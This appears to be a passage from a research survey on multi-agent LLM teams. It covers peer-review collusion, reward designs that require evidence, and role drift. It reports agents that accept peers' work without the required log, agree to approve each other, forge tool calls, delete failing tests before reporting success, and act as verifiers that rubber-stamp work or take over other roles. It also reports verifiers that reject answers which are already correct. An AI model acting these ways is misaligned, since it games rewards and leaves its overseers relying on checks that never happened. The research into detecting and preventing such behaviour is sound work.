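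*PROVE* traces this change in the records that Shi and colleagues released. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule before they first accepted without evidence. Agents that were still rejecting accepted in the next episode 63.8% of the time after such a reflection and 11.4% of the time after other reflections. With Claude Opus 4.6, all 100 agents wrote a relaxing reflection first, and the two rates were 97.2% and 0%.

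Agents become more likely to break the rule against accepting without support as more of their rejections are marked wrong. In a new run of Qwen3.6-27B, the chance of a first unsupported acceptance rose from 30% after one rejection was marked wrong to 83% after the third. By the sixth episode, every agent had accepted without support at least once. After an unsupported acceptance earned a reward, the agent accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

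These rates don't prove that the reflections cause the acceptances, since the discouraging feedback also stays in memory and could cause both. *Sticky Collusion* partly tests the causal link, using the same game with two message rounds instead of five. It saved each pair's history after the second mutual acceptance, then replayed it with one thing changed. The test covered 15 pairs for each of three models.

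When the rewards stopped without notice, the pairs still colluded in 78% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Deleting all private reflections as well lowered the rate to 66% for GPT-6-Luna and 90% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stayed at 100%. Once established, collusion therefore doesn't depend much on the reflections, perhaps because the chat and the reasons for past verdicts also record it. The reflections could still matter when collusion first develops, which this test did not cover.

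The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes self-reinforcing error as the central risk of memory that stores an agent's reflections. One remedy it covers is to make the agent cite specific past episodes for each lesson. That would probably not help here, because the agent could cite several real episodes in which rejecting was the wrong verdict. The feedback about the peer's work is accurate, but the agent wrongly concludes that it may ignore the rule.

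### Rewarding evidence instead of outcomes

PROVE (Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence) trains the agents to keep the rule by changing only the training reward. The game's prompts, memory and feedback stay the same.

| What the reviewer received | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log, and the work is correct | +1 | −1 |
| Complete log, and the work is faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No complete log | −1 | 0 |

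Training includes cases with and without the log. When the log can't be sent, rejecting is always better by 1, however often the peer is right. When it can be sent, a correct verdict earns 1, so an agent that rejects everything without reading it misses rewards.

A simple program checks whether the log arrived. It cuts the log into 50-character pieces and requires at least 99% of them to appear word for word in the peer's messages. No language model judges the evidence, so the agents cannot earn the reward by persuading one.

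Other work supports rewarding the process as well as the result. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained models against several flawed verifiers while an exact one scored every step. The models eventually stopped learning anything from verifiers that looked only at outcomes. *RLVP* (2026) recommends combining an outcome reward with a penalty for a specific bad action that a program can detect.

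The second part of the method is to credit each call to the model separately. A run contains hundreds of calls, and only a few are verdicts. Each type of call gets the reward for what it affects:

- **Verdict:** the reward in the table.
- **Message:** the average reward for both agents' verdicts.
- **Reflection:** the reward for the same agent's verdict in the next episode.
- **Work on the agent's own task:** +1 if the final answer is correct and −1 if not.

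Training compares each call with the corresponding call in other runs of the same tasks, which is more precise than giving the whole run a single score. Suppose one run contains one unsupported acceptance and the others in its group contain two. With a single score, that run would be above average, so training would reinforce everything the agents did in it, including the acceptance. When calls are compared separately, training discourages the acceptance and still reinforces the run's correct rejections.

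The last type of reward protects the agents' ordinary work. The same weights produce both the tasks and the verdicts, so training the model only to review can make it worse at that work.

### What the training changed

The training used 192 interactions of six episodes each. *PROVE* then tested the model on ten new task sequences over the original ten episodes.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
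| Episodes in which both agents accepted without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
| Runs with at least one such episode | 100% | 10% |
| Single verdicts that accepted without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved, including runs where the log could be sent | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first three rows cover runs in which the log could not be sent. The change in task success was too small to detect, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so a modest loss is possible. The improvement lasted beyond the six episodes used in training. In episodes seven to ten, trained pairs colluded once in 40 episodes, while untrained pairs colluded 39 times.

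A model that rejected everything would score even better on the first three rows, so the condition in which the log can be sent is a more demanding test. In that condition, the trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time once the complete log had arrived, almost the same as the 92.0% before training. Acceptances of correct work with the full log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts (95% interval for the gain, 0.0 to 21.5 points), while acceptances without it fell from 47.5% to 33.0%.

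That last figure is still high, partly because the program that checks for the log is too strict. In 36.4% of these cases, the peer had sent the complete log with extra formatting characters, which the program did not recognise. In another 27.3%, at least 90% of the log had arrived. When the check ignored formatting characters, acceptances without the log fell from 35.0% to 21.0%.

*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes the same risk, that a reward can follow its written rule exactly and still miss what the rule's author intended. It recommends applying the rule to the untrained model's records first. In the paper's own training data, 26 of the 71 successful runs that counted as violations were counted that way because the rules refused a legitimate action.

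The trained agents' improvement at catching faulty work also needs a closer look. Across both conditions, they rejected 70.4% of faulty work, compared with 25.0% before training. The reported percentages translate into the following counts:

| Condition | Faulty work accepted before | Faulty work accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Log cannot be sent | 21 of 26 | 1 of 26 |
| Log can be sent | 18 of 26 | 15 of 28 |

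Nearly all the improvement comes from the condition in which agents should reject everything. When the log could be sent, the trained agents still accepted about half of the faulty work. They had learned to wait for the evidence, but there is little sign that they got better at finding faults in it.

Trained and untrained agents got similar feedback. After a rejection without the log, the review marked the verdict wrong 86% of the time for trained agents and 91% for untrained agents. But trained agents wrote a reflection that relaxed the rule in only 32% of cases, compared with 78% for untrained agents. Even after such a reflection, they accepted in the next episode only 9% of the time, compared with 72% before training. In one run, a trained agent responded to the feedback by planning to ask for the log in pieces.

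Training also helped when only one agent received it. When paired with an untrained agent, the trained agent accepted work without consulting the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner still did so in 69.0%. A developer can therefore prevent most mutual unchecked acceptance by training one agent, but the untrained agent will still often approve the trained agent's work without checking it.

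Without further training, the trained model also kept collusion between 0% and 1.7% over six episodes when the researchers reworded the rule or changed the message limit to 100 or 400 characters. The untrained model colluded in 40.0% to 51.7% of episodes under the same changes.

The only ablation, a test that removes part of a method, removed the reward for the agents' own tasks. After four of the twelve training updates, the full method had reduced collusion over six episodes from 43.3% to 8.3%, with 86.7% of tasks solved. Without that reward, collusion was 25.0% and 80.8% of tasks were solved. The researchers did not train a version that rewarded outcomes instead of evidence, or one that gave each run a single score. The only support for rewarding evidence and for avoiding a single score is therefore the mathematics and the success of the whole method.

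The method also needs training tasks with known answers and a program that can confirm that the evidence arrived. It doesn't suit rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and nobody has shown that a model trained on this rule will follow a different one. The evidence must come from a source the agents cannot alter. *PROVE* notes that agents in the Hugging Face incident forged tool calls in their own records, and suggests signed tool outputs as a safeguard.

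If a developer can run the check during normal use, the harness can simply reject any acceptance that arrives without the log, and no training is needed. Training is more useful when the check exists only in the training environment, but the evidence that the behaviour carries over to settings without the check comes from small variations of one game.

### Whether it is collusion

Calling this behaviour collusion may seem unfair, because the rule makes it impossible to accept anything, most of the work is correct, and a sensible employee might also settle for a colleague's summary. *Sticky Collusion* describes the first acceptances as "a reasonable adaptation" and criticises only agents that continue after learning that the rewards have stopped.

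Some of its smaller tests also make it seem less likely that the agents were conspiring. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete log had arrived, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent truthfully said "no". In 60 answers, colluding agents never falsely said that it had. When a partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for a favour, colluding agents accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 27 cases.

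No agent verified the work, however often it was correct. An approval is useful only if approved work is more likely to be correct than other work. For the untrained Qwen model without logs, the figures in *PROVE* imply that 85.5% of accepted work was correct, compared with 87.0% of all work. The approvals therefore gave the principal no evidence that the work was correct, and a principal that relied on them would have treated 21 of 26 faulty results as checked. The prompt also instructed agents to maximise their reward while complying with the verdict rule, so it did not permit them to break the rule for a higher reward.

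This reply shows that the agents broke a rule to earn points in a way the principal did not intend. Collusion also requires one agent's behaviour to depend on the other's, and the evidence for that is weaker. Untrained agents accepted without the log in 72.5% of verdicts when paired with another untrained agent, and in 69.0% when paired with a trained agent that rejected almost everything. Most of them would apparently have accepted regardless of what their partner did.

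A few pairs fit the definition better. In *Sticky Collusion*, 5 of 15 Gemini pairs and 4 of 15 DeepSeek pairs openly agreed to accept each other's work, but no GPT-6-Luna pairs did. The only collusive episode among the trained Qwen agents also began with an exchange of favours, when one agent planned to "simply accept her task if she accepts mine". Most other cases would be more accurately called "parallel rule-breaking".

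Separating two agents restores checking only if each agent's behavior depends on the other. *Sticky Collusion* stopped the rewards and replaced one member of each pair with a fresh agent. The newcomer never accepted without checking the log, but the remaining agent still accepted without checking it in 73% of verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The rates for GPT-6-Luna and Gemini were lower than with the old partner, so the partner had some influence. If the rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept without checking the log too.

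### Shorter memory and changed incentives

Shi and colleagues found that limiting the agents' history reduces collusion. *Sticky Collusion* compared a change to memory with several other changes, all made after collusion had formed. The figures are the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, rewards continue | 83% | 100% | 100% |
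| Rewards stop, with a notice | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Rewards stop, all memory deleted | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Deleting the agents' entire memory was the only change in the table that worked for all three models, but the effect did not always last while the rewards stayed in place. Pairs began colluding again within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek.

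A shorter memory might be a compromise. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, agents that remembered only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the rewards ended. Those that remembered five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and then stopped. But agents with a memory short enough to lose the misleading feedback also lose useful lessons from their mistakes.

*The Memory Curse* (2026) found a different problem with long histories. In games that pit self-interest against cooperation, agents with more memory often became trapped in cycles of retaliation. Training an agent to reason about the future reduced the problem without shortening its memory, an approach similar to training the reviewer.

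The 10-point penalty failed even though it made rejecting the better choice on average. The penalty for accepting without the log equals the reward for a right verdict, so when 87% of the work is correct, accepting loses 1.3 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. But an agent with frozen weights reacts to what it sees, and it may not have seen this difference in a test of four episodes. When the peer's work is correct, accepting earns 10 points and loses 10, which leaves the same net of zero as rejecting. Rejecting scores better only when the work is faulty. The audit message, which named the violation, had a larger effect than the unexplained penalty on all three models.

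Penalties worked better in a longer pricing game. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices for 300 periods. On a scale where 0 is the competitive Nash price and 1 is the monopoly price, sellers told to avoid undermining profitability reached 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market reduced this to 0.24. A penalty that grew with the size and duration of the overcharge reduced it to 0.08, even though the agents saw only their lower profits, not the penalty rule.

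These sellers had far more time to learn, and the penalty applied from the start instead of after a habit had formed. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model, with seven runs per condition. A principal also has to know the competitive price to calculate such a penalty, just as it has to know whether the log arrived to penalize unsupported acceptance.

A principal can also pay agents to report each other. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated ten agents that each paid a deposit. An agent exposed as a colluder forfeited its deposit to the agent that reported it. With no deposit, every agent colluded. With model randomness turned off, collusion disappeared among Gemini agents at a deposit of 1,000, ten times the reward for a task, and among DeepSeek agents at 2,000.

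Anonymity and rewards for reporting both affected collusion. At a deposit of 1,000, removing anonymity raised DeepSeek's collusion rate from 63% to 85%. This scheme suits hidden agreements, where only the members know the plan. It adds little to peer verification, because the harness can already detect a missing log.

The most effective remedy in *Sticky Collusion* was to make the rule possible to follow. After pairs of agents had colluded, the researcher told them they could now send complete logs, then gave one agent faulty work. The other agent accepted it in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. The remedy worked immediately, without erasing the agents' memories or imposing a penalty.

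The researcher knew what to repair because the game's designers had built in the fault. In a real team, the cause may be harder to find, but a useful sign would be that reviewers often reject correct work for missing evidence. A developer could then let reviewers open the log directly, or add a verdict for work they could not check that isn't scored as a mistake.

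## Role drift: when agents stop doing their assigned job

The pairs in the last section stopped checking because they relaxed the rule in their private notes, even though their models' weights never changed. Training can also lead an agent away from its job, and an agent with frozen weights can do another agent's work in a message it sends. Researchers call both problems role drift, but the two have different causes and need different remedies.

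In *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker use "role drift" to mean the change described in the first section, where training on the team's final score gradually leads an agent away from its job without lowering that score. Maliha and colleagues use it to mean a single message that exceeds the authority of the sender's role. This can happen without any training, and the agent may return to its role in the next message.

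Two related faults are goal drift, a departure from the overall goal, and constraint drift, the weakening of a rule as it passes through a team. The table gives an example of each fault in the software team.

| Fault | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role drift through training | How the role prompt affects the agent | The orchestrator, trained on the score of the finished report, writes the date filter itself and has the coder copy it |
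| Role drift in a message | What one message does | The auditor tells the coder to redesign the page instead of testing the filter |
| Goal drift | The goal an agent pursues | The coder, asked for a correct report, keeps trying to make it faster |
| Constraint drift | The force of a rule | The summariser leaves out a ban on editing the live database, and the coder edits it |

### Goal drift and constraint drift

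*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests for goal drift with a simulated stock trader. The system prompt gives the agent a goal, such as making a profit, while other messages press it to pursue a competing one, such as cutting emissions. The agent can drift by buying the wrong shares or, when its goal changes partway through, by failing to sell shares it no longer needs.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift* and found almost no drift over 30 steps. But when these models continued the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, several drifted in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. Inherited drift is a concern for teams because an agent often starts from a record that another agent wrote.

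An agent can also neglect the team's goal by overdoing its own job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that keeps rejecting answers that already satisfy the task. This is almost the reverse of role drift, so holding the verifier more strictly to its role could make the problem worse.

The proposed remedy is a steering agent, which reads the messages agents hand over and can add a note or send a message back. In a team with five roles, an untrained steering agent that stepped in at every handover lowered the average score by 7.1 points and raised turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, it raised the score by 5.3 points. An extra supervisor can therefore make a team perform worse unless it has learned when and how to intervene.

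*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines constraint drift as a safety rule losing its practical force during a run. This can happen even when every agent stays in its role. In one example, a rule against deleting files outside one folder turns into an instruction to clean up irrelevant files. In another, permission to read production settings becomes permission to edit them. Pressure to finish a task can also weaken a rule, as when an agent deletes a failing test before reporting success.

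Li and colleagues propose keeping each rule as a signed record outside the agents' conversation and checking every critical action against these records. An agent that had received a bad summary would still be unable to delete the file. *Agent Behavioral Contracts* (2026) also enforces written rules while agents run, and derives a limit on the agents' expected drift.

### How training can weaken a role prompt

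To measure what a role prompt does, Cao and colleagues compare one model's predictions under two prompts. The role prompt describes the job in full, while the neutral prompt omits the instructions that define the role. For a possible next token v after the text h, the role utility is

u(h, v) = log p(v | h, role prompt) − log p(v | h, neutral prompt).

A positive value means that the role prompt makes the token more likely.

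For example, suppose a decomposer splits questions into sub-questions for a separate solver. Given a question about the population of the country where Mount Everest is located, it should first ask which country that is, then ask "What is the population of #1?", where #1 stands for the solver's first answer. If it writes "Nepal" in place of #1, it has done part of the solver's job.

Suppose the model writes "#1" with probability 0.6 under the role prompt and 0.3 under the neutral prompt. The role utility of "#1" is log(0.6/0.3), or 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 0.35 and 0.33, the utility falls to 0.06, so the role prompt has almost lost its effect.

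Cao and colleagues give the word "utility" a mathematical basis by proving that the model under the role prompt behaves as if it maximised this quantity, with a penalty for departing from its neutral predictions. But the result holds for any two prompts under which the model gives every token some probability, so it describes the model but isn't evidence that the model has a goal.

Training on the final score can weaken the effect of the role prompt, even though every agent receives the same payoff. The reward depends on whether the final answer is correct, not on which agent found it. If a weak solver often fails on "the population of #1" but succeeds on "the population of Nepal", outputs that contain "Nepal" get above-average rewards, so training makes them more likely.

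### The Role Anchor penalty

Cao and colleagues' remedy, Role Anchor, adds a penalty for changing the effect of the role prompt. Training then maximises

average reward − λ × (sum of the agents' role losses),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At each position in the text, the method takes the five tokens that the model considers most likely and subtracts their average utility from the utility of each. It does the same with a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The role loss is the average squared difference between the two sets of values.

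The table shows this calculation for two candidate tokens instead of five. Each cell in the middle columns lists the probability under the role prompt, then the probability under the neutral prompt.

| Situation | "#1" | "Nepal" | Utilities minus their average | Role loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.40 | 0.69, −0.69 | 0 |
| Role prompt loses its effect | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.50, 0.53 | 0.06, −0.06 | 0.40 |
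| Fewer planted answers under both prompts | 0.84, 0.60 | 0.07, 0.20 | 0.69, −0.69 | 0 |
| More planted answers under both prompts | 0.28, 0.08 | 0.63, 0.72 | 0.69, −0.69 | 0 |

Subtracting the average lets the model improve without raising the loss. When it learns to write "#1" more often under both prompts, the loss stays at zero because the role prompt still favours "#1" over "Nepal" by the same factor.

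The last row shows a weakness of the method. The decomposer now writes "Nepal" 63% of the time under its role prompt, up from 20%, yet the loss is still zero because it would do so even more often under the neutral prompt. The penalty preserves the difference the role prompt makes but doesn't guarantee the behaviour the developer wants, so the developer still has to test for that behaviour directly.

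Role Anchor also assumes that the role prompt worked before training. Cao and colleagues checked this on the original models and found fairly small effects. The decomposer planted answers in 13% of sub-questions under its role prompt and 21% under the neutral one. In a second team, an agent followed the evidence in 58.0% of cases, and the role prompt raised this to 65.9%.

### Two trained teams

That second team answers yes-or-no questions from Wikipedia. One agent writes a search query, a search program with no trainable parts finds a passage, and a reader answers from it. To test whether the reader still used the evidence, the researchers swapped the passage for one that implied the opposite answer. For example, one question was whether two mountains are in the same state. The original text placed both in California, and the swapped version moved one to Nevada, so a reader that keeps to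 its role should change its answer from yes to no.

Cao and colleagues report that evidence-following accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.54 during training on the final score, close to the 0.51 or so that a reader would get by ignoring the passages. In the other team, the share of sub-questions with planted answers rose from 0.14 to 0.60, and it tripled during a single pass through the training data.

The table gives the averages of three runs near the end of training. It puts evidence-following slightly higher than 0.54, at 58.9%.

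| Measure | Trained on final score | With Role Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Reader team: correct answers | 44.7% | 38.0% |
| Reader: follows swapped evidence | 58.9% | 86.9% |
| Reader: correct with an unrelated passage | 18.7% | 3.0% |
| Decomposer team: correct answers | 55.0% | 29.7% |
| Decomposer: sub-questions with planted answers | 59.6% | 14.3% |

The reader still used the passages to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 44.7% to 18.7% when the researchers gave it an unrelated one. Both versions scored below 50% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing should get about half right. The reader had instructions to say when the passages don't support an answer, so training may have improved its accuracy partly by making it decline less often.

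The effect on accuracy of keeping the reader in its role is uncertain. The table suggests a loss of 6.7 percentage points. But in a separate comparison of penalty strengths, the reader team got only 34% right without a penalty and 41% with a weak one, which also raised evidence-following from 75% to 90%. Accuracy without a penalty differed between the two comparisons by more than the apparent 6.7-point loss.

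Training on the final score raised the decomposer team's accuracy by 31 points, from 24% to 55%. With Role Anchor, which made the decomposer keep to its role, the gain was only 5.7 points. The gain was 86% smaller on average across the three runs, with a spread of 19 points, or 82% smaller when calculated from the average accuracies.

Cao and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from the decomposer doing the solver's job. The rise in planted answers makes this plausible, but the penalty may also have prevented some legitimate learning. With the penalty, the decomposer's successive weight updates pointed in almost unrelated directions. They take this to mean there was little left to learn without the shortcut, but a penalty that obstructed learning in general could produce the same pattern.

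They also found that the penalised updates no longer moved the model in the "drift direction", which they defined as the average update during the period of fastest drift. That average also includes anything useful the model learned then. A better control would train the decomposer without the penalty and have a program reject any sub-question that contained an answer. The remaining gain would show how much the team could learn within its roles.

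The experiment also put especially strong pressure on the decomposer to drift. The decomposer had 7 billion parameters and the solver only 0.5 billion, a gap the researchers chose partly to increase that pressure. The decomposer was also given the passages containing the answers.

### When training keeps the jobs separate

Joint training doesn't always erode the division of labour. In *Stronger-MAS* (2025), a planning agent and a tool-using agent trained together on path-finding succeeded on 96% of tasks. Swapping the two trained models cut success to 6%. The agents had clearly learned different jobs, but not necessarily the ones in their prompts. For example, a team in which the decomposer plants answers and the solver copies them would probably also fail if the two models were swapped.

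Agents can develop roles that nobody assigned. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes seven agents in a game that involves gathering apples and cleaning. After training, three agents gathered 57 to 60 apples each, three cleaned and gathered none, and one barely moved.

The same work found much less cooperation in a kitchen game. When both agents could reach everything, the team scored well without coordinating, and each agent could also deliver dishes alone. When the layout forced them to work together, the trained team still made deliveries, but neither agent delivered anything alone. A high team score is therefore better evidence of cooperation when no agent can do the whole task.

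Hiding the passages from the decomposer could prevent some role drift without a penalty, because the decomposer could then plant only answers it remembers. However, it may also split the question less well. Changing the reward is another option. According to *Avalon-M1* (2026), few training methods for teams of language models give every agent the shared reward unchanged. Some train only the planner and freeze the workers, while others estimate how much each agent contributed.

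### When a message exceeds the sender's authority

Role Anchor needs access to the model's weights and probabilities. Agent Trajectory Control (ATC), by Maliha and colleagues, instead inspects each message before the rest of the team sees it, so it also works with models that a developer can use only through a provider's interface.

ATC keeps a contract for each role and a list of the speech acts the role may perform, such as asserting, questioning, delegating or verifying. In one example, a memory writer announced that the user should choose option B because it was cheaper. The memory writer was allowed to store the price but not to recommend an option.

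ATC converts each message into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the message does. Example messages for each role define a region of the vector space. The drift score is a weighted sum of four kinds of evidence, with the weights in the last column. The averages come from a pilot sample of messages that the researchers labelled with a fixed rubric.

| Part of the score | What it measures | Average in role | Average when drifted | Weight |
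|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departure | How much of the vector lies outside the role's own region | 0.18 | 0.57 | 1 |
| Leakage | How much of the vector lies in other roles' regions | 0.11 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Speech acts | A classifier's confidence that the message performs acts the role may not perform | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.5 |
| Contract | Prohibited behaviours present plus required ones missing | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
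| Weighted total | | 0.36 | 1.47 | |

Departure and leakage tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.76, so a drifting agent usually moves towards another agent's job. The contract part of the score counts whole breaches and averages 0.31 across drifted messages, so at least 69% of those messages broke no written rule.

To correct a message, ATC calculates the nearest vector within the sender's role, with a penalty for resembling other roles. A language model then rewrites the message to match that vector. The researchers prove that the vector scores at least as well as a simpler correction on ATC's own measure, but the proof doesn't cover the rewritten text. ATC also scores the rewritten message, but the published procedure sends it to the team regardless of the score.

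Maliha and colleagues tested teams of ten and twelve agents on EntCollabBench, a set of company workflows with restricted permissions and approval steps. The strongest alternative was a fixed workflow that set the order in which agents communicated.

| Team | Tasks solved: workflow | Tasks solved: ATC | Messages in role: workflow | Messages in role: ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 68.1% | 74.6% | 82.6% | 91.8% |
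| Ten agents, five model families | 67.5% | 75.8% | 80.4% | 92.7% |
| Twelve agents, at least five families | 66.8% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 93.5% |

ATC also did best on the other two benchmarks. The twelve-agent team repaired 44.2% of software faults on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for the fixed workflow. Both rates are well below the 68% to 71% that single agents reached in Chen and colleagues' comparisons, so the gain may not carry over to stronger systems.

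The drift score on EntCollabBench also fell from 0.29 to 0.11 in the twelve-agent team, but this is weak evidence because ATC uses the same score to detect drift and to guide its corrections. The share of messages in role is more independent, but an automated judge decided which messages counted, using a fixed rubric. Maliha and colleagues don't identify the judge, and they acknowledge that it may be biased. Task success is the best evidence of the three because it comes from the benchmark.

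The drift score also doesn't match the judge's findings. The judge found about a third of messages out of role in twelve-agent teams that had only role prompts. If those messages scored like the drifted messages in the pilot, and the rest scored like the in-role ones, the average would be about 0.72, but the reported average is 0.41. The pilot used different traces, so the scale may have shifted, in which case it is unclear what a given score means.

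It is also unclear why tasks succeeded more often. ATC effectively gives every message a second draft, and the tests had no baseline that rewrote every message without considering roles. Without the rewriting step, the team still solved 69.7% of tasks, compared with 59.2% for teams with only role prompts. The researchers don't explain how detecting drift without rewriting messages would produce this gain. The full method used 15.2 model calls per episode, compared with 12.4 for teams with only role prompts, which is surprisingly few if each rewrite takes its own call.

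Strict enforcement can also do harm. In an audit of 100 messages in which roles legitimately overlapped, ATC's corrections were harmful in 5.6% of cases. Quadrupling the leakage penalty raised this to 18.4%.

A checker of this kind would also miss some drift caused by training. If the reader answers "yes" from memory instead of from the evidence, its role still allows that message, even though the reader arrived at it the wrong way. Detecting this takes a test such as swapping the evidence and seeing whether the answer changes.

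### Whether drift that raises accuracy is a fault

A principal that only wants correct answers might welcome the decomposer's drift, since the team got 55.0% of answers right when the decomposer planted answers and 29.7% when the penalty held the team to its roles. Roles are a means to good results, and drift may show that the developer divided the work badly. If the decomposer can find the answer in the passages, having a much smaller solver find it again adds little, and the developer could remove the solver.

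Some overlap between roles can also be useful. A planner and a verifier, for example, both need to reason about evidence. When Maliha and colleagues tried to remove all overlap, task success fell from 76.4% to 69.8%.

Cao and colleagues reply that developers divide the work for reasons the final score doesn't measure. A decomposer that leaves the answers to others can hand the sub-questions to several cheap solvers at once, and a person can inspect each step. A reader that relies on retrieved passages can update its answer when the facts change, while one that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer.

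In their tests, Role Anchor lowered the reader's score by 6.7 points on ordinary questions and raised it by 28 points when the evidence changed. These results suggest that the penalty improves the reader's overall score when more than roughly 19% of questions concern facts that have changed since training. The true threshold is probably higher, because the swap test gave the reader a relevant passage, while a deployed reader depends on a search program that sometimes fails to find one.

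Cao and colleagues also argue that planted answers may not work with a different solver. They didn't test this, and the opposite seems at least as likely, because almost any solver can copy an answer.

There is therefore a stronger case for calling drift a fault in the reader than in the decomposer. A developer who needs neither cheap solvers nor an inspectable record may lose little when a decomposer plants answers. But even that developer should know it happened, because a gain of 31 points looks like evidence that the team has learned to divide questions and solve the parts. Someone who believed this might use the decomposer on documents that only the solver is allowed to read.

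### When the drifting agent is a supervisor

When a verifier drifts, the team may lose the check the principal added it to provide. In one of Maliha and colleagues' examples, a verifier that should have checked a plan started directing the next steps and gave the memory reader a job. ATC rewrote the message so the verifier offered to check whether the retrieval step matched the task and whether the executor had enough evidence.

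The verifier's plan might have been better than the original, but nobody would have checked either one. If the verifier later reviews work that follows its own plan, it is likely to repeat its own mistakes, much like a supervisor that runs on the same model as the coder. Other agents may also assume the plan is already approved because the verifier sent it.

*TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured how often supervisors take over other agents' jobs. A planner reads the full requirements but cannot edit the code. An executor edits the code but sees only a short brief. A verifier reads the requirements and the executor's evidence, then passes or fails the work. In some runs, the operating system's permissions enforced these limits. In others, only the prompts defined the roles, and the agents shared tools and messages.

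Verifiers tried to edit the executor's code 256 times when roles were defined only in prompts, and 72 times when permissions were enforced. The pass rate did not differ significantly, so a developer who looked only at results could easily have missed the change in the verifiers' behavior. But the study covered only 25 tasks, which may be too few to detect a modest effect on the pass rate.

Permissions did not keep every agent in its role. Executors' attempts at planning rose from 261 to 416 when the system enforced permissions, perhaps because they could no longer see the full requirements and had to fill the gaps themselves. Permissions can block an edit, but they can't stop an agent from writing a plan in a message, so a developer would need to add a check on messages to prevent that.

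A verifier can also neglect its job without taking over someone else's. In a separate *TeamBench* experiment that mixed models across roles, verifiers approved 49.4% of the failing submissions they judged. Some approved work without opening the executor's evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. In a team that ran entirely on Gemini-3 Flash, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. In the same study, people who worked alongside agents often approved work quickly too.

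Training on the final score could put similar pressure on a verifier, though neither of the teams that Cao and colleagues trained had one. Suppose the coder often fails and a stronger verifier can repair the code. Rejecting the code takes another round and may lead to another failure, while repairing it without reporting the fault gets the reward at once. Training would then favour a verifier that writes code and approves it. The team's score would rise, but the principal would no longer have an independent check on the code.

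A developer can remove this shortcut by denying the verifier permission to edit and rewarding it for correct verdicts instead of the team's result. As with the reader, the developer can then test whether the verifier uses the evidence by showing it the same program twice, once with a log of passed tests and once with a log of failed ones, and checking whether its verdict changes.
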